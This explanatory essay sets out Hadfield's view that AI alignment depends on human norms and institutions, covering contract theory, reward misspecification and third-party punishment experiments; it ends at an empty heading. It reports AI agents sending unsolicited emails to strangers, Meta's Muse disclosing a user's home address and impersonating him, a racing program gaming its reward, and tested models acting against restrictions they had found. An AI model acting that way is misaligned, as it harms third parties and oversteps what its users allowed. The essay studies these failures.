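# Human Normative Infrastructure and AI Alignment

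## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as the relevant people would want it to. Most research on it starts from individuals, with developers collecting signals of what people prefer and training a system on them. A smaller body of work, which the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield began in the late 2010s with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, starts from groups. It holds that people follow a group's norms because its members share judgments about what is acceptable and penalize what is not. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on a user's behalf, would therefore have to recognize those judgments and respond to them. Hadfield calls the practices and institutions behind the judgments, from gossip to supreme courts, normative infrastructure.

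An episode from December 2025 illustrates the failure these researchers worry about. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a project in which language-model agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals in public view. On 22 December its co-creator, Adam Binksmith, told ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and to count an act only once the recipient had confirmed that it was welcome. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers, according to the project's own account, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed one of them from the logs. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, using a trick that reveals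 the email address behind a code change on GitHub. On Christmas Day it sent him a long thank-you email, checked that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, and logged the act as complete.

Pike wrote publicly that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop." Binksmith then barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents had already begun preparing unrequested contributions to open-source software instead, and within the hour he had to bar those too. He conceded to Willison that his team had not really thought through the behaviour before, and that people had reacted worse than the team would have predicted.

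Nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone, and few employers would think to tell a human assistant that. Most recipients never answered, which a person would probably have taken as a hint to stop, but the agents kept emailing. Still, the episode is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents also fell short of their actual instruction, since hardly anyone confirmed that the emails were welcome. And they could state the norm once someone had objected. After the complaints, one of the models, GPT-5.1, wrote that kindness which nobody can decline is a form of pressure. But the agents had not looked for the norm in the reactions of the people they were writing to.

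### The thesis in plain words

In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield (2025) argued that people's preferences and values are largely a product of their group's shared judgments, which keep changing. She rejected the usual picture of alignment, in which developers extract preferences and values from individuals as data and build them into a model, as a poor account of humans and an unsafe basis for machines. According to the abstract of the same talk for ICML, a machine-learning conference, every human society has the alignment problem of getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Societies solve it by bringing behaviour into line with classifications of conduct that the group reaches through formal and informal processes, not by giving everyone the same preferences.

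Hadfield thinks a person dropped into an unfamiliar community could work out its rules by watching. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she gave the example of a commuter on a bus who notices how the other passengers respond when somebody swears, or when nobody gives up a seat to a pregnant woman. The commuter is only trying to get to work, but learns something about what the group accepts. A model that answers questions or writes summaries usually gets no such feedback while it works.

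### Alignment, rewards and preferences

The definition of alignment leaves open who the relevant people are. In Patel's *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (2025), Hadfield said she had heard Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, define alignment as doing what the designer or owner intended. She finds that too narrow, partly because the market already deals with such failures when customers stop using an agent that does the wrong thing.

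*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reported a case of this kind from September 2026, in which Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the man arrived late at night, messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that it was unclear at the time whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. Either way, Robb could complain to Meta or stop using the product, whereas Rob Pike had no product to stop using. Hadfield is mostly concerned with people in Pike's position, and with the rules against fraud, breach of contract or price-fixing that protect them when somebody else's agent acts.

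Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number, and adjusts so that actions that brought high numbers become more frequent. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. It gives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the program learns to maximize the total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The rule is easy to write for chess, say one point for a win and none for a loss, but nobody knows how to write it for "be a good assistant", and any attempt will leave out circumstances that matter, as a contract does.

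The usual way to avoid this problem is preference learning, which means training an AI system on signals of what people prefer, such as ratings, choices or demonstrations.

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward.
- Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations. Given a record of what a person did, an algorithm searches for the reward function that would best explain those actions.
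- Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, puts a written list of principles in place of many of the human ratings. A model judges answers against the list, and developers train on its judgments.

Hadfield treats a constitution as another way to record the same content as a preference signal, though strictly a constitution is a text. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) likewise groups constitutions with human feedback as policing, in which a supervisor, or a model that imitates one, compares outputs with a standard and training then corrects the deviations. Hadfield objects that the standard stays fixed after training while the community's own standard changes.

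### Norms, sanctions, equilibria and institutions

A norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group expect one another to follow and that they enforce with sanctions. A sanction is any penalty that people impose in response to conduct. Hadfield's examples range from a raised eyebrow to fines, prison and exclusion from the community, according to *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a September 2020 seminar. The account also distinguishes norms from written rules. The written rule is to stop at a red light, but someone who sees car after car run the light on an empty road at night may conclude that doing so is acceptable there.

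In game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour as long as everyone else's stays the same. Driving on the right is an example, since it is sensible only where others do it too. Hadfield extends the idea to morality. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," she said in the Schmidt Sciences interview. Values in this sense arise from how a whole group interacts, and they can shift quickly when people start to behave differently or expect others to. In 2020 she gave the example of face masks. Wearing one in the street a year earlier would have broken an unspoken rule, and a model trained on people's ratings from 2019 would have learned that rule.

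Hadfield uses "institutions" in the economist's sense, to mean the rules of the game in a society. Courts and legislatures are institutions, and so are kinship, religion and the office conversation about who left the milk out, if that conversation follows a pattern others can predict. In her theory, members of a group learn from institutions which conduct they may sanction, so that everybody sanctions the same things. She and the political scientist Barry Weingast worked out how this coordination can hold, using a model that starts from enforcement and derives obedience from it.

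### Who developed the view

Hadfield came to AI from the economics of contracts and law. She earned a doctorate in economics and a law degree at Stanford, taught at Berkeley, Toronto and the University of Southern California, and by her own account turned to the theory of law after finding little in her field about what law is. Conversations around 2016 and 2017 with her son Hadfield-Menell and other AI safety researchers led her to work on alignment. He was then at Berkeley, and the two wrote papers on incomplete contracts and on arbitrary rules. She returned to Toronto in 2018, was the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society from 2019 to 2023, and has also advised OpenAI on policy. She is now a professor of government and policy and of computer science at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts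 Institute of Technology, according to his profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The other centre is Google DeepMind, where Joel Leibo and his colleagues study simulated societies of learning agents. The two groups overlap, and Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues gave a joint tutorial, *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (2024), at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where Leibo covered institutions and social dilemmas. But they differ over foundations. Hadfield and Weingast model people as pursuing their own interests as well as they can. Leibo's group drops that assumption in its theory of appropriateness, and has since moved to a "patchwork" view of alignment in which no single objective governs every context.

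### A descriptive, a technical and a normative claim

The thesis bundles together claims that need different kinds of evidence, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

The descriptive claim is that human groups stay orderly because their members reliably sanction the same conduct. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell make a strong version of this claim, which doesn't require members to have any innate concern for others. If self-interested people have reason to sanction what the group classifies as wrong, others will comply to avoid being sanctioned. The three concede that the behavioural sciences have not settled why anyone would take the trouble to sanction a stranger.

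Hadfield described one piece of evidence to Schmidt Sciences, an experiment in which she and her colleagues showed people pictures of clothing. Some had to say whether an outfit had short sleeves, and others whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less likely to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had short sleeves. So judging conduct seems to be a different task from describing it, which matters to anyone who collects human labels as training data. The result doesn't show whether sanctions or conscience do more to hold a group together.

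Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's technical claim is that an AI agent must be able to predict how the community's institutions would classify an action and how likely a sanction is, and adjust its behavior accordingly. Agents would have to do this when they act, because no developer can load the answers in advance. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence.

A listener at Hadfield's 2025 talk raised what may be the hardest objection to this claim, asking why human feedback could not extract the mental model of the group's norms that each person already has. Hadfield granted that people have such a model and that an agent would need to build one too. But she answered that the norms keep changing, so an agent that has learned them once still needs what she called sensors for the state of the community. This narrows the disagreement, because preference learning may be enough in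 practice if norms change slowly, or if a model trained on ratings can catch up by reading a few recent exchanges. Early results on catching up are not encouraging. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a group that ignored anyone who broke an unstated rule, and found that the newcomers copied other members' personal quirks along with the rule.

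The normative claim is that we should want AI agents to fit in. Hadfield is wary of making it. She told Patel that she works from a "purely positive standpoint", economists' language for describing and predicting without recommending. People will want agents that follow their rules for the same reason a club wants members who do, because the alternative is chaos. But that gives a reason only to people who value the order in question. Elsewhere she makes recommendations, which cannot be derived from any model of how groups enforce rules. The 2026 essay holds that AI agents should, at a minimum, not displace people's power to determine the norms, laws and values of their communities. In her talk she objected to researchers choosing good values for a model because this is "fundamentally undemocratic".

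An agent that predicts sanctions well could use that skill to break rules when nobody is looking. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore also ask for normative compliance, which means keeping to the group's classifications even when a violation would go unsanctioned. How desirable compliance is depends on the group. When a questioner brought up social institutions such as marriage and religion, Hadfield replied that there are certainly terrible values and terrible communities, and that dealing with them is a human problem. An agent that learned and followed the norms of one of those communities would be both competent and compliant in her sense.

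## Why instructions and reward functions are always incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI agent's reward function to a worker's contract. Both specify how actions are rewarded, and both leave things out. Employers and workers can still work together because custom and law supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI agent will also need access to custom and law to fill the gaps in its reward function.

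### A reward function as a contract

Economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The ideal agreement between them is a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) has the same form. If its numbers matched what people value in every situation, the behavior that earned the agent the most reward would also be best for the principal. In practice they match only in the situations the designer thought about. When OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the program circled a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

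Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison. A worker has her own interests and needs a reason to put the employer's first, whereas an AI system has no goals until a designer supplies them. They answer that a conflict arises as soon as training starts on a reward that differs from what the designer wants, because the system and the designer then pursue different objectives. This answer is convincing for the boat-racing program but less so for a language model, which learns from an enormous body of text before anyone trains it with rewards.

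Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it omits exceptions the parties presumably intended, such as no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop and no payment for rotten peas. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and drafting a clause for each one they can would cost more than it is worth. A clause about conduct that no court could verify, such as how hard somebody tried, would be useless. Designers of reward functions likewise overlook side effects, stop when further engineering gets too expensive, and cannot reward what no known method can teach a system to recognize.

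Some gaps are deliberate. Parties to a contract who expect to learn more may leave a term open and renegotiate it later, or leave it to a judge who will know more about the dispute than they do now. A developer who releases a system and adjusts its rewards afterwards makes a similar choice, and accepts some misalignment in the meantime.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that whoever writes a contract may do better to leave out a term even when it would be easy to write and enforce. One of their examples is a teacher whose school can measure test scores but not creative problem-solving. Suppose the teacher has ten hours a week for the two, and pupils' gain in each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so every extra hour adds less. On a fixed salary, a teacher who cares equally about both spends five hours on each, and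 the pupils gain 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47. If the school then pays a bonus for test scores so large that the teacher cares only about them, the teacher spends all ten hours on test preparation. The gain in test scores rises to 3.16, but the gain in problem-solving falls to zero, so the total is 29% lower than before.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI training. In its model, a trained system responds partly to what its evaluators reward and partly to what the principal values. A similar teacher who gave problem-solving half the weight of test scores would spend eight hours on tests and two on problem-solving, for a total gain of 4.24, a loss of only 5%. The damage therefore depends heavily on how far the agent shares the principal's aims, which the model takes as given.

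Wang and Huang define the incompleteness of a contract as (*N* − *K*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of qualities that matter and *K* is the number that the evaluation covers. They expect incompleteness to grow as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools make 55 and a hundred make 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. This argument assumes that every quality needs a separate check that takes some minimum amount of resources. A language model acting as judge can assess many qualities at once, though it will probably miss some.

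Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. They conclude that a designer may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly so that the unreliable reward for accommodating other drivers has any effect.

### Optimizing part of what people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how much harm can result from omitting something people value from a robot's objective. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world, the objective includes only *J* of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only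 for revenue and engagement quality. The true value is the sum of all four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100.

The numbers below show one possible path for the system if it starts with high diversity and well-being and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
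| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, since revenue and engagement start out low. After true value peaks, every further gain in the rewarded sum lowers it, and the last step raises the reward by 0.14 while lowering true value by almost 2 units. A developer who watched only the rewarded sum would see steady progress throughout.

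Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, and that the true value can fall below any given level. The second result requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the table, attributes can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

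The theorem concerns an objective that nobody revises and an optimizer that never stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the harm disappears if the robot leaves the omitted attributes as they are, though it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting things nobody has listed. People can also prevent the harm by repeatedly replacing the objective with whatever matters most at the moment, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. The theorem is good evidence against fixed objectives, but it doesn't show that an agent must consult a community, because neither remedy involves norms.

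A reward function can also go badly wrong by rewarding something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its real goal and, by mistake, one-twentieth as much for being at an intermediate place. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long wait elsewhere, so it earns the highest average reward by staying at the intermediate place forever.

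### The robot and the vase

The best-known example in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper comes from a 2016 list of safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box it delivers. After the robot is deployed, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward function doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks the vase over and keeps delivering boxes.

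A person hired on the same terms, a fixed sum per box and no clause about vases, would walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's implied terms, which courts and custom add to the written ones. One of these implied terms penalizes breaking the vase. The employer might charge the worker for it or fire her, other employers might hear of it, and she might feel ashamed. Both sides rely on implied terms when they make the deal. The employer can forget to mention vases without much risk, and the worker knows that nobody will hold her to an unreasonable duty, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked her out.

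Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the story to show why giving the robot a general rule against disturbing things would fail. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase may be sacred, and the patients themselves may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely. On this account, the worker's common sense is a sense of what the people around her would sanction.

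Most people would probably walk around the vase even if nobody could find out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield account for this by treating guilt and shame as internalized penalties. That is plausible, and they cite research in which very young children spontaneously criticize others for breaking the arbitrary rules of a new game. But including guilt and shame makes the explanation hard to test, because any decent act can then count as avoiding a sanction.

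They then extend the argument to machines and conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on normative resources outside the reward that designers write for a particular application. An agent that did this would predict what the community judges wrongful, as in Hadfield's later idea of normative competence, and count that prediction against an action when choosing what to do. They did not build such an agent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which also treats a reward model as a contract, describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework.

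### Language models as contracting parties

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, applied the argument to language models. Hadfield is one of the seventeen authors. They define a contract as a pair (*a*, *r*), in which *a* is the model's tendency to produce some outputs rather than others and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answering prompt *x* with output *y*. In training on human feedback, developers estimate *r* from raters' choices, on the assumption that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability

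*e*^*r*(*x*, *y*₁) / (*e*^*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *e*^*r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 should thus win about 73% of comparisons. Raters can judge only a finite number of answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. It may, for instance, give long answers high scores whether or not they help anyone, and the language model then learns to be wordy.

Stanczak and colleagues draw remedies from social norms, welfare economics and contract law. They suggest, for example, updating models as norms change and choosing rewards that protect the worst-served group of users. They deliberately leave out how to implement these remedies, so the paper is more useful for understanding the problem than for solving it.

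The contract metaphor also fits poorly in places. In their account, a model rejects a contract when training fails to bring it to the desired output, which is very different from a worker turning down a job. They concede that treating alignment as a contract to complete has a more serious problem, because it focuses on the designer and neglects the conflicts over who writes the terms. Rob Pike, who got the unwanted thank-you email, had no agreement with the agent that sent it.

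### What models already pick up from text

The robot in the story had only its reward to go on. A language model has read many descriptions of people breaking things and other people getting angry, and would hardly need to be told about the vase. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured this kind of knowledge. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make pairs such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate each pair was, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any single participant's ratings were. GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that year, did better than 97.8% of participants.

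The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who gave their own opinions while the model had to guess the average. The models also shared some systematic errors. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while Americans rated it 6.4. Still, this is strong evidence that training on text supplies many of the terms that designers leave out. It arguably confirms the 2018 conjecture, since human writing is a normative resource outside the reward, but it also weakens the case for building anything further.

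A model that can predict a norm may still fail to follow it. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models requests with unstated requirements. For example, a model asked to "delete old documents to free up space" should keep active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The agents could not ask the user questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

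*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) tested more recent models in a similar way in October 2026, with 110 harmless office requests. In one, a manager wants to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off a calendar that the whole company can see. Agents had five tries at each task and could pass by completing it safely or by asking first. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm on all five tries in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. Li and colleagues picked tasks that another OpenAI model usually failed, so agents presumably do better in ordinary office work.

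Their breakdown of the failures shows that GPT-6 Astra failed 4 of the 26 tasks that depended on an unstated social norm, but 21 of the 61 in which a document or message stated the limit. In 15 of those 21, it had found the restriction and acted against it anyway. For this model, at least, missing terms were the smaller problem. It more often failed to do the other thing Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had asked for, which is to give weight to a known restriction when deciding. DeepSeek V4-Pro, by contrast, failed all 26 of the social norm tasks.

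Hadfield argues that no model can learn norms once and for all, because they are local and incomplete and change over time. In her talk, she gave the example of a rule against drawing only white men, which gives the wrong result when a user wants pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A graphic designer would know that, or would ask whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* casts actors of color as the American founders. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a bar in a region where drinking is unacceptable.

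Differences of place and time seem the weaker part of this reply, because an agent can often read a company's policies or ask its user where they live. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agents rarely failed to find the relevant document. Incompleteness is a harder problem. When the medical equipment is urgently needed and the vase is sacred, the community may not have decided yet what the worker should do. In that case, neither training data nor careful observation will reveal the answer, and she would have to ask somebody whose ruling the others will accept, such as an elder or a court.

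## How groups hold rules in place through shared classification and sanctions

A group may follow an elder's ruling about the sacred vase even if the elder has no police. The economic model behind Hadfield's view of alignment explains how. She and Weingast published the model in 2012 and restated it for political scientists in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014). It has no government, and it assumes only that agents pursue their own interests, without caring about fairness or each other. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore think it can apply to AI agents as well as to people.

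### Two buyers and a seller

The model has one seller and two buyers, Ann and Ben. Each buyer pays in advance for a weekly delivery. Now and then the seller gets a chance to save money at one buyer's expense, for example by switching to a slower carrier. Both buyers see what happened, but no court will help the victim. A buyer's only sanction is to stop buying for a week. Hadfield and Weingast assume that it takes a boycott by both buyers to deter the seller.

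The following numbers fit those assumptions. A delivery costs the seller $6, sells for $10 and is worth $15 to the buyer. Cheating saves the seller the $6 and leaves the buyer with something worthless. Everyone values a dollar next week at 90 cents today. Losing one customer's $4 profit next week therefore costs the seller $3.60 today, and losing both customers costs $7.20, so only the joint boycott costs the seller more than the $6 saved by cheating.

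If nothing deters the seller, each buyer gets cheated one week in five. Buying is still worthwhile, because four-fifths of $15, minus the $10 price, is an average gain of $2 a week. Suppose the seller has just cheated Ann, and that a joint boycott now would end 60% of the conduct that each buyer objects to. Each buyer's average gain would then rise to $3.80 a week. The table shows the total value to each buyer of this week and all later weeks.

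| | Ben boycotts | Ben keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| Ann boycotts | Ann $34.20, Ben $34.20 | Ann $18, Ben $20 |
| Ann keeps buying | Ann $20, Ben $18 | Ann $20, Ben $20 |

A lone boycotter loses $2 and changes nothing. If both boycott, each gains $14.20, including Ben, who wasn't cheated this time. But neither will boycott without expecting the other to join.

### Why the buyers need a single scheme

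Ann and Ben may disagree about what counts as cheating. If Ann keeps no stock and Ben has a full warehouse, a late delivery stops her production but hardly affects him. Hadfield and Weingast assume that nobody can observe another person's standard. Buyers who followed their own standards would therefore often boycott alone, Ann over lateness and Ben over something else, and lose $2 each time. Telling each other about their complaints would not help much, because a boycott deters the seller only if the seller can foresee it, and nobody can foresee complaints that rest on a hidden standard.

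They need a classification scheme, a shared way of dividing actions into those that group members may sanction and those they may not. Whatever produces the scheme is the group's classification institution. It could be a merchants' guild, village elders or a supreme court. If the guild rules that a delivery more than four days late is a breach, Ann, Ben and the seller can all classify a late delivery the same way, and each knows that the others can too.

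The guild's scheme will not match anyone's private standard exactly, but it has to come close enough to be worth defending. Let *r* be the share of the wrongs a buyer suffers, by her own standard, that the scheme also counts as wrongs. Let *V* be the value of a proper delivery, *P* the price, *θ* the chance of being cheated when nothing deters the seller, and *δ* the weight of next week's money relative to this week's. A buyer who expects her boycott to establish deterrence for good will take part if

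*r* > [(1 − *δ*)/*δ*] × [((1 − *θ*)*V* − *P*)/(*θV*)].

With the numbers above, a buyer will help enforce the scheme if it covers at least 7.4% of what they object to. A buyer who gave next week half the weight of this one would need it to cover two-thirds. So patient people will help enforce a scheme they mostly disagree with, as long as the alternative is no deterrence at all.

Ben still needs a reason to join the boycott, because Ann's loss is already in the past and he would rather go on trading. Hadfield and Weingast find one in the same private information that made the scheme necessary, since nobody else can see whether the guild's rulings still suit him. If he boycotts, the others go on believing that they do. If he keeps buying, Ann and the seller conclude that he has given up on the scheme, so Ann stops boycotting and the seller goes back to cheating. Ben therefore punishes the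 wrong done to Ann to keep an arrangement that protects him.

Hadfield and Weingast proved that these strategies and beliefs form an equilibrium. In later work Hadfield calls such a state a normative social order, in which members of a group reliably sanction what the shared scheme classifies as wrong, and so mostly avoid doing it. The order depends on members' confidence that others will sanction violations. If the seller thought each buyer was only 80% likely to boycott, the expected loss would fall to $5.76, and cheating would be profitable again.

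The proof shows only that such an order is possible. It covers three agents, and a single missed boycott ends the arrangement. In a town of ten thousand, hardly anyone would notice one person's failure to join in, so the wish to send a signal would presumably be much weaker. The model also doesn't explain how a group arrives at a scheme. *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017) argues more generally that game-theoretic accounts of law can show why people might comply, but cannot predict which legal systems will emerge or what institutions those systems will have.

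### Norms as a result of enforcement

Hadfield and Weingast start their model with classification and sanctions because they want to explain why people enforce norms, and why they all enforce the same ones, whereas most theories try to explain why people obey. For example, a requirement to deliver within four days becomes a norm only when the guild has ruled on it, buyers are ready to boycott a seller who breaks it, and the seller expects them to do so. A model that started with the norm would have to assume all three conditions.

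An announcement is enough to get drivers to use the same side of the road, but the seller would still like to cheat after the guild has ruled. In this model, the enforcers are the ones who have to coordinate, and an announcement will not get them to do so unless the scheme also serves their interests.

Another reason the model leaves out police is that they did not exist for most of human history. Even a modern state relies on officers who choose to make arrests and officials who choose to obey courts. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that many foreign aid projects to build the rule of law failed because they set up courts and legal codes without changing what people expected one another to enforce.

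### The attributes of a workable scheme

A buyer deciding whether to boycott has to predict how the institution will rule and whether others will make the same prediction. Hadfield and Weingast derive from this the properties that a classification institution needs, which they call legal attributes.

| Attribute | What it means | Why enforcers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The scheme protects everyone whose help the sanction requires | People whom it ignores gain nothing by joining in |
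| Publicity | Everyone can consult the rulings and the reasoning | Buyers have to know when to boycott |
| Clarity and uniqueness | One recognized authority settles gaps and contradictions | Buyers who read the scheme differently end up boycotting alone |
| Stability | Classifications do not swing widely | A costly boycott today pays off only if the scheme protects the buyer later |
| Prospectivity and congruence | Rulings apply to future conduct and match the announced rules | The seller has to know what to avoid |
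| Generality | People can reason from existing rules or cases to new ones | No institution can list every situation in advance |
| Impersonal, neutral and independent reasoning | The answer does not depend on who works it out | Favoritism makes rulings hard to predict |
| Public reasoning and open process | People can present their own facts and arguments | Only Ann knows why lateness hurts her, and she needs a chance to explain it |

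The list resembles the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's account, from the 1960s, of what makes a system of rules count as law. Philosophers often defend such features as fair, whereas Hadfield and Weingast argue that selfish people would not enforce any rules without them. If that is right, even people with no interest in justice have a reason to want neutral courts.

The proof assumes a clear, public scheme and shows that it can sustain an order. The case for neutrality and open hearings is less rigorous and rests on informal reasoning about what would make buyers confident. Universality is also narrower than it sounds. If two nobles can ruin a seller without help from the peasants, the scheme can ignore every wrong done to a peasant and remain stable, so the model does not rule out an unjust order.

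### Culture and law

A village without elders or courts can still have a classification scheme, which its members learn by watching one another. Hadfield and her co-authors call this kind of order culture. They call an order legal when an identifiable person or body states the classifications and can deliberately change them. Medieval Iceland had a Law Speaker, an official who could settle what the law was, but no central body to enforce it.

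In their tutorial, Hadfield and colleagues arranged classification institutions by formality, from emergent practices through elders, religious leaders and monarchs to legislatures and courts. They arranged sanctions the same way, but a group's sanctions need not be as formal as its classification. For example, a court may find that a merchant broke a contract, while other merchants do most of the enforcing by refusing to trade with the offender.

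Culture works well in a small group whose members lead similar lives. As a group grows and its members' occupations and beliefs diverge, they face more cases that custom does not cover and disagree more about the cases it does cover. Hadfield thinks this creates a demand for law. A legislature can require seat belts from a certain date, and drivers and police can all adjust at once, whereas a custom changes only as people notice one another behaving differently. An AI agent would also have to infer a culture from how people behave, but it could look up a law. Some researchers want to build digital institutions for agents to consult.

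### Strangers who pay to punish

The model depends on third-party enforcement, meaning sanctions by people whom the conduct did not harm. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested for it in Zurich in experiments published in 2004. In one, 66 students played in groups of three for points worth real money. The first student received 100 points and could give up to half to the second, who had none. The third had 50 points and could spend them to reduce the first student's earnings by three points for each point spent. The players were anonymous and played only once, so a selfish third student would have kept all 50 points.

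About 60% of the students in the third role spent points to punish a first student who gave away less than half. When the first student gave nothing, the third student spent 14 points on average, which took 42 points from the first. That left the first student with 58 points on average, still more than the 50 they would have kept by sharing equally.

Another experiment, with 72 students, used a game in which each of two players gained by keeping their points, but both ended up better off if both gave them away. When only one player gave, 46% of observers punished the other. They punished much less when neither player had given, as if the partner's selfishness were an excuse. On average, a player who exploited a generous partner gained 10 points and lost 10.05 to punishment.

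In another comparison, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment for every 10 points a split fell short of equal, while unaffected students spent about 2.1. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, had also found third parties milder than victims. They noted that the Zurich sanctions were too weak to make antisocial behavior unprofitable, though this could be because each game had only one third party. The number of punishers matters here because a single boycotter doesn't deter Hadfield and Weingast's seller either.

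Students in Zurich may not be typical of people elsewhere. For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran similar games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city workers. The stake was a day's local wage. An observer received half a day's wage and could pay a fifth of that to take 30% of the stake from a player who shared too little. Two-thirds of observers were willing to pay when the player shared nothing.

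Groups varied widely around this average. Only about 28% of the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania would pay to punish, compared with over 90% of the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Age, education, income and wealth explained little of the difference. Groups also disagreed about what deserved a sanction. In a related game, where the person receiving an offer could reject it and leave both players with nothing, people in six of the 14 non-student populations also rejected overly generous offers. That fits the idea that people learn from their group what to punish.

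According to ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020), a later study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies also found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and how social norms influence it. Third-party punishment may be rare in other species. *Human and nonhuman norms* notes that many animals retaliate against those who harm them, but that researchers have been unable to get laboratory chimpanzees to punish a thief who stole from someone else. Chimpanzees and macaques reportedly break up other animals' fights, which may be a simpler form of third-party punishment.

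### What happens outside the laboratory

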